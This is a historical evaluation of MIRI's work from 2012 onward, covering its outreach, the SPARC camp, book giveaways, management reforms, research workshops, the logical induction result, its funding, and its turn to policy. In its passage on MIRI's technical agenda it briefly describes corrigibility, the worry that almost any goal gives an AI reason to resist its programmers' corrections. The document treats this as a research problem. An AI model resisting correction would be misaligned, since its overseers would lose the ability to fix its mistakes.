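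In the second half of 2013, MIRI published sixteen interviews with experts on subjects from computer chips to biotechnology, including one with Karnofsky about how to make research transparent. Each took only a few hours of staff time. MIRI concluded that interviews were its most efficient way to meet useful people and learn how outsiders thought. Muehlhauser planned to publish at least four a month in 2014, up from fewer than three.

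Muehlhauser also noticed that graduate students kept asking which questions they could work on, while experienced professors did not. His clearest example of a student doing useful work was Nick Beckstead, who wrote a philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future. Beckstead did so partly because of conversations with the Oxford institute, so MIRI could claim little credit. Muehlhauser proposed publishing short descriptions of research projects for other students to take up. This would cost far less than a journal and meet a need that students had expressed.

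### The summer camp

SPARC, the camp for exceptional high-school mathematicians, held its first session in August 2012. The organisers filled it by writing directly to students they wanted. In the comments on *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a reader compared SPARC's dates with those of seven established summer programmes and found that three would still be running when it began. The reader suggested starting a week later in future to avoid competing with them for the same students.

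The Center for Applied Rationality took over the camp, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later supported it with $304,000 and then another $560,000. Together, the grants were almost 29 times the $30,000 Muehlhauser had estimated for a single session, though they were meant to pay for more than one. The camp was still running in 2026. The institute also planned an undergraduate version if it could raise the money, but there is no sign that it ran one.

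SPARC reached the mathematical community Muehlhauser had in mind. Evan Chen's *Outreach for High School Math* lists four summers as a junior counsellor there between 2015 and 2019, and four years organising its admissions. Over the same period, Chen helped lead the American olympiad team and set problems for its selection tests, experience that could help the camp find talented students.

It's harder to tell what the camp changed, and Muehlhauser had published no target for it. A count of alumni who later worked on AI safety would help, but it would overstate the effect, because the organisers chose unusually able students and some of them would have found the subject anyway. The institute's share of the effect is smaller still, because it helped to start SPARC but other people then ran the camp and paid for it for more than a decade. An early donor could reasonably take some credit for the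 camp's existence, but not for everything its students did later.

### Harry Potter and the olympiads

MIRI carried out the plan to print the opening of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and in 2013 it gave away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. The paperback stopped partway through chapter 17, so readers who wanted to continue would go to that chapter on the book's website. Chapter 17 got noticeably more visits than the chapters around it, and from this Muehlhauser estimated that 100 to 400 people a month were arriving from the paperback.

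Whenever someone first donated to MIRI or helped with its research, Muehlhauser asked how they had come across it. By the end of 2013 the most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by Yudkowsky's Sequences. From this MIRI judged that "indirect" outreach, which interests people in reasoning well, worked better than telling them about dangerous AI. The answers show where MIRI's supporters came from, but not how many readers became supporters or how many would have found the story free online without a paperback.

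The 2012 proposal also included sponsoring the International Mathematical Olympiad and sending bright students *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection of essays. MIRI's 2013 reviews mention neither. Others later took up the idea of giving books to olympiad students. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of the Harry Potter story to winners of the 2020 olympiad and of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. A private donor paid for the project before the fund's parent organisation had decided whether to approve it. One of the fund's managers defended the focus on mathematics olympiads partly on the grounds that winners who liked the book could go on to existing camps, SPARC and a similar one in Europe.

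A larger giveaway in Russia did not include that second step. In *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum* (2025), Mikhail Samin described a crowdfunded Russian edition unconnected to the 2019 grant. From December 2022, his group sent copies to about 1,500 winners of Russian and international olympiads, including more than 60 medallists from the international contests in mathematics and informatics. A reader had warned in 2012 that unsolicited books would look like spam from cranks, but this giveaway avoided that problem because all the recipients had asked for the book.

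Samin had contact details for all 1,500 but no time to follow up, beyond emailing some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme that a couple of them then joined. He believed that nearly everyone of Russian origin working on AI safety had come to it through the story, but he offered this as an anecdote. Of the two olympiad medallists who replied to him, one had got into AI safety partly by reading the story ten years earlier and thought the plan very reasonable, while the other saw no value in giving it to potential researchers. Printing and posting the books proved easier than following up. Talking to even a few dozen of the medallists would have given better evidence than either reply.

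### AI researchers

*Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* promised a historical study of scientists who had given up dangerous work or begun to campaign about it. This is almost certainly the study that Sotala published in 2013 as "A brief history of ethically concerned scientists", which had about 4,500 page views by early 2014. The study was meant to provide lessons for persuading AI researchers, but MIRI's review of 2013 doesn't mention using them that way.

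MIRI interviewed sixteen people, including several researchers interested in general AI, such as Ben Goertzel and Laurent Orseau. It did not interview any of the three people the 2012 proposal had named as top priorities for outreach: Shane Legg of DeepMind, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

Direct persuasion seldom seemed to work. Muehlhauser and his colleagues gave talks on controlling superintelligent machines at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies, to audiences he recalled as 15 to 40 people. He had no specific evidence that these talks had brought in anyone new. A talk to about 50 people at a conference on effective altruism, the movement for doing good with the help of evidence, did lead to some donations. Staff also raised the subject with strangers at networking events, which he judged to have produced "negligible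 value" because the strangers lacked too much of the background. He reached this conclusion after trying several ways of presenting the case. But these were mostly general audiences, so the results don't show much about what patient discussion with a few leading AI researchers might have achieved.

### Strategic research

Strategic research got more attention in 2013 than in 2012. Shulman went from spending 40% of his time on AI risk research to spending nearly all of it on strategy, and Yudkowsky spent most of the first three months of the year on strategy too. MIRI's strategic and explanatory output included four papers it published itself, four written for journals and four chapters in an academic book, though the chapters dated from 2011 and 2012. MIRI's list of this output doesn't include an AI risk model written in MATLAB, another of the institute's 2012 projects. MIRI kept some of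 its strategic work private, so the model may have been part of that work.

The institute still decided to spend only a minority of its research budget on strategy. MIRI explained that good strategic research was valuable but "difficult to purchase". Few people had the knowledge and ability to do it, and newcomers couldn't easily catch up because so little of the earlier work was written down. This was awkward because the institute had recently offered donors a series on how to purchase AI risk reduction. It could readily pay for explanatory writing, but no longer seemed to think that worth much, and it couldn't find people to do the research it did consider worthwhile.

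Doing the research also made Muehlhauser less hopeful about quick answers. He wrote in MIRI's review that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question, such as when powerful AI will arrive. Such an update would raise a 50% probability to about 67%. He took this as a reason to involve more researchers, since the stakes were high. But he concluded that MIRI should stop running large strategic projects itself and instead explain what was already known and describe the open questions for others to study.

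Muehlhauser based these judgments on his own impressions and on conversations with a few people who followed MIRI closely. He acknowledged that MIRI had no quantitative way to measure whether its strategic and explanatory work was achieving its aims, and suggested surveying the people it hoped to influence as a first step.

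## Did the institute become the research organisation it described?

The institute did become a research organisation, though more slowly than Muehlhauser had hoped, and by 2024 it was putting policy and public campaigning ahead of research. The change began six months after the funding series, when Muehlhauser wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that twelve years of conferences and blogging had built a community large enough for the institute to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He said qualified researchers were now available if the institute could afford to hire them.

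The institute had just handed over two of its main public programmes. CFAR had become a separate organisation, and Singularity University had bought the Singularity Summit. As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name. It put most of the proceeds into a fund for a Friendly AI team, so the sale did little to pay for daily operations.

Eight supporters promised to match donations to the institute up to $115,000, and MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) listed what the money would help pay for. Yudkowsky would publish "Open Problems in Friendly AI" as a series of posts. The institute would also produce e-books, Sotala's survey and a short introduction to timeless decision theory, and it would try to recruit enough mathematicians to start a Friendly AI team. Much of this came from Muehlhauser's June series. The wiki wasn't on the list, though the institute said it was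 still estimating the cost and value of other projects.

Donors had given $93,000 by the time of MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reported that the drive met its goal on 20 January, fifteen days after the original deadline. The total with the matching money was $230,000, just under half the price of the wiki.

### The management reforms

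Muehlhauser listed ten reforms in June 2012 as preparation for a Friendly AI team. The institute completed several, but its later operational reviews don't mention some of the others.

| Reform planned in June 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeper and better accounts | Interviews in July 2012, a new payroll system and donation database by the end of 2013, accrual accounting by early 2015 |
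| New website | Launched in 2012, with another planned for the new name |
| Slides for major donors | No mention |
| Standard policies, in case of a tax audit | New policies in 2013, some of them needed for insurance |
| A more profitable Summit, closer to AI risk | Sold |
| Separate CFAR | Done in 2012 |
| Board of trustees for fundraising | No mention |
| Endowment for core researchers | A fund for a Friendly AI team, from the Summit sale |
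| Seek and follow advice from heads of research groups (two reforms) | No mention |

Selling the Summit helped the institute concentrate on research, but it defeated one purpose of the original reform, which was to earn income besides donations. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports $1,237,557 in contributions that year. Excluding its volatile cryptocurrency holdings, MIRI received about $97,000 from investment gains, interest and dividends, and about $12,000 from e-books and a giving scheme. It still depended on donors for more than nine-tenths of its income.

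Muehlhauser's recollections also cast some doubt on the 2012 prices. In May 2012 he told Karnofsky's readers that the institute now tracked the costs of its major projects in detail. But in his review of MIRI's operations at the end of 2013, he recalled that in mid-2012 he often couldn't enter project costs on a form because nobody had tracked them. Both statements could be true if the records covered only the largest projects. Even so, the estimates he gave donors that June probably rested on less cost data than the donors supposed.

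By the end of 2013, MIRI could get things done much more easily. Its office was a few blocks from the Berkeley campus, contractors had taken on more than 2,500 hours of work in a year, and it had won an exemption from the annual cap on visas for skilled foreign workers. The volunteer programme was less successful. More than 450 people had signed up, but together they did only about 25 hours of work a month.

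Muehlhauser regretted that he and his deputy had made so many of these improvements themselves, because it left them little time to work out how to measure MIRI's progress. He admitted that he had never set deadlines for doing so. For a donor, the lack of such a measure was the most serious gap, since improvements like better payroll software don't show whether the research is good.

### What the workshops produced

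The research programme began with an experiment from 11 to 17 November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász worked on a single problem at the institute's office. Its main purpose was to find out how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, but they also got a result, which became "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic".

The problem goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could write a sentence asserting its own falsehood. The group used probabilities instead, and required a system to know its own probabilities in the following sense:

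If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

Here φ is any sentence and P(φ) is the probability the system gives it. The system can determine its own probabilities to any finite precision, but never exactly. Suppose a sentence G states "the probability of G is below one half". If P(G) were below one half, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G. If P(G) were above one half, the system would assign G probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly one half. The system avoids the paradox because it can never determine which side of one half P(G) falls on.

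This mattered to the institute because an AI that rewrites itself has to judge its own reasoning. Suppose it accepts a new version only if it can prove that version will behave safely. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one must show that whatever its successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. To avoid this, the AI can approve only successors that use a weaker logic than its own, and after enough rewrites that logic would be very weak. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

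MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, attended by 35 researchers. The first lasted three weeks, though only five of its twelve participants stayed throughout. Fifteen of the 35 had a PhD and three held faculty posts. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know the existing results and how to write for journals.

Muehlhauser also judged that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined, but the earlier output was small. For 2000 to 2012 he counted a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers, although the December 2012 fundraiser had advertised more than 30 research papers. By Muehlhauser's later count, Karnofsky had been right that the institute published little work on its stated goal. Muehlhauser maintained that Yudkowsky had made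 far more progress in private, but outsiders couldn't check this.

### "Open Problems", two years late

"Open Problems" was still unfinished in October 2013. When Karnofsky asked that month who at MIRI was doing what, Yudkowsky replied that he needed to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps on Facebook.

Some descriptions had appeared by then. The first covered the economics of self-improving machines, which Muehlhauser decided was strategy rather than Friendly AI theory. Another explained the Löbian obstacle and took about two months of researchers' time, as much as he had allowed in 2012 for Yudkowsky's work on the entire list. MIRI then tried a less time-consuming method. Yudkowsky posted rough notes to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into readable posts, the first of which appeared in December 2013. The 2012 proposal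 had divided the work in much the same way.

Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* shows how little the institute had managed to explain to Karnofsky, its best-known critic. He began by saying that he and his advisers, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, often thought MIRI's strategy was bad, but added, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why."

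Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results to a careless project just before it finished its AI, because he thought the builders would have to design for safety from the beginning. Steinhardt thought the timing depended on how much technical work was done. Enough of it might let developers add safety late, but the less there was, the earlier they would have to build safety in, and someone would then have to persuade them to do so.

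Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained by statistical methods. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" with that, as long as people understood the algorithm and the system only supplied information. He was much more worried about parts that choose actions, especially those that choose how the AI changes itself. Testing did not reassure him, because a superintelligence would face conditions that no test had covered, whereas after a thousand good draws from the same barrel, the next will probably be good too. Steinhardt answered that a system which blindly repeated whatever had worked before wouldn't function well enough to be dangerous.

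Yudkowsky's point about testing seems to hold up against Steinhardt's reply, since a system can work well in familiar conditions and still fail in new ones. But Muehlhauser thought, awkwardly for MIRI, that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a machine designed for safety. So MIRI was developing theory for a kind of AI it did not expect the fastest developers to build.

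### Researchers and an agenda

At the end of 2013, a year after the pivot, MIRI had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended the ratio, saying he wanted researchers to spend nearly all their time on research. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined as research fellows in April 2014 and Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015, bringing the number of full-time researchers to four.

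A gift of about $525,000 in 2013 from a new donor, Jed McCaleb, let the research programme grow sooner than Muehlhauser had planned. But he thought recruitment in 2014 fell short of his goals, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to run it. The December 2012 appeal had suggested that researchers were waiting to be hired and the institute lacked only the money to pay them.

How Soares got the job doesn't quite fit the 2012 plan to find brilliant mathematicians and then teach them about AI risk. He worked through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses, and by Muehlhauser's account could not have attended a workshop in 2013 without doing so. He may well have had unusual ability all along, but the free reading list helped MIRI find him at a tiny fraction of the cost of a summer camp.

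Fallenstein and Soares then wrote the technical agenda that Muehlhauser had wanted since his internship. MIRI released the overview in December 2014 and some of the supporting papers in 2015. The agenda covers six topics under three questions: how to design a machine that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to make it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and how to specify good goals. Four of the six topics fall under the first question, because Fallenstein and Soares thought it offered the most problems people could already work on.

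Some of the problems in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* remained in the agenda. The "non-Cartesian" predictor, which has to treat itself as part of the world, became part of a topic on realistic models of the world. Working out a utility function from people's actual decisions became part of "value learning". The agenda dropped the microeconomics of self-improvement. Its most important addition was "corrigibility", the problem of building a machine that lets its programmers correct it, even though almost any goal would give it a reason to resist. The agenda assumes that the first version will contain mistakes. Karnofsky had objected in 2012 that the institute's plan made no allowance for mistakes, so the two sides were now closer on this point.

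MIRI also published more than Muehlhauser had led donors to expect in 2012, when he planned to keep much of the agenda secret. In 2014 it offered a public overview and a study guide, and supported fourteen local groups where about 85 people had attended workshops on its research problems. It may have withheld some dangerous ideas, but it had now published enough for outsiders to judge its work.

### Logical induction

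The best-known result of this period is "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues released in September 2016. It deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The definition of pi determines all its digits, so under this assumption each possible value of a distant digit should already have probability 0 or 1. That makes the theory useless for deciding how confident to be about a digit no one has calculated. Any real machine must make such guesses because it doesn't have time to prove everything.

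The paper describes a market in which each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. Each day, a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit, counting every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far leave open. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

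Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, and only a tenth of the claims turned out true. A trader could grow rich by repeatedly selling those shares, which this condition rules out. The prices must therefore settle towards 10 cents, even for digits the reasoner has no time to calculate, as long as no fast strategy can find a further pattern in them. In the same way, the reasoner learns to trust many true statements long before it can prove them. It also learns to estimate its own probabilities accurately, which connects the result to the first workshop.

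"Logical Induction" proved that a logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined bets make almost no profit. It is far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, so it may give bad answers for a very long time, and it has no bearing on what goals a machine should have. But it was a precise answer to a problem that the 2013 workshops had repeatedly worked on. MIRI's recruiting also deserves some of the credit, because Garrabrant and his coauthor Tsvi Benson-Tilsen were visiting researchers there in 2014.

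### The funders' verdicts

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015, and Soares replaced him. Muehlhauser became a research analyst at GiveWell, whose co-founder had advised donors three years earlier not to fund the institute. The summer fundraiser that Soares (2015) announced raised $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had raised in one drive. The next year's drive, described in *MIRI update and fundraising case*, raised $589,248 towards a goal of $750,000, and later gifts made up the difference. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell Labs, put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million in this period.

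Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had meanwhile changed his mind about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once assumed experts must have good reasons for ignoring the problem, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more AI researchers, he found that most had not thought about the risk. He now believed that no established field had the relevant expertise.

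The fuller account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, attributes the change mostly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its reception. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was so close to MIRI's. It won wide attention, and none of its critics used his argument about tools. Learning more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

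Karnofsky credited MIRI with better operations and more focus, and saw no clear case of anyone having considered these risks more carefully than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He did not say that MIRI's technical work had persuaded him. He said Bostrom had made much the same case as MIRI "more clearly and carefully", which suggests that clear writing mattered more than MIRI had assumed when it cut back on explanation in 2013.

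Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, giving $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research. After consulting its technical advisers and outside reviewers, it compared the work they had examined to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still made the grant because it was unsure of that assessment, wanted more people and more approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved recognition for raising the problem early. One of MIRI's supporters called the judgment of its progress quite unfair.

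Logical induction improved MIRI's standing. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed the result very favourably. One enthusiastic review is rather thin support for a sevenfold increase, but it came from the kind of expert whose absence Karnofsky had complained about in 2012. Open Philanthropy was also funding more of the field by 2017, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like it was endorsing MIRI's approach over all others. Further grants followed, including about $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

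### Closed research, then policy

By the time this money arrived, MIRI was already moving away from the work that had earned it. MIRI announced in *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* that it was starting to explore new research directions. In 2018 it adopted the secrecy Muehlhauser had planned in 2012, with a policy of keeping new results private by default for fear that they would help others build dangerous AI sooner.

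MIRI also grew. Its plans for 2020, made when it had around 30 staff, allowed about $5.5 million for pay and new hires and another $0.8 million for other costs, more than half of which was rent. The total was over six times its budget of about five years earlier. Donors could see much less of the work they were funding than in 2014, when MIRI released fourteen technical papers and reports on about a fifth of that budget.

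By the end of 2020 MIRI had told its supporters that the new research was not succeeding as it had hoped and that its leaders were looking for other approaches. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Malo Bourgon, who had carried out many of the operational reforms in 2013, was its chief executive by then. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which they argued for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

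MIRI's approach to donors had also changed. Muehlhauser wrote the 2012 series for donors who wanted each project justified in detail. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee explained that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. The employee said this, rather than secrecy, was why MIRI declined to publish exhaustive lists of outputs and costs, and that it was asking for money only from donors who could accept this approach.
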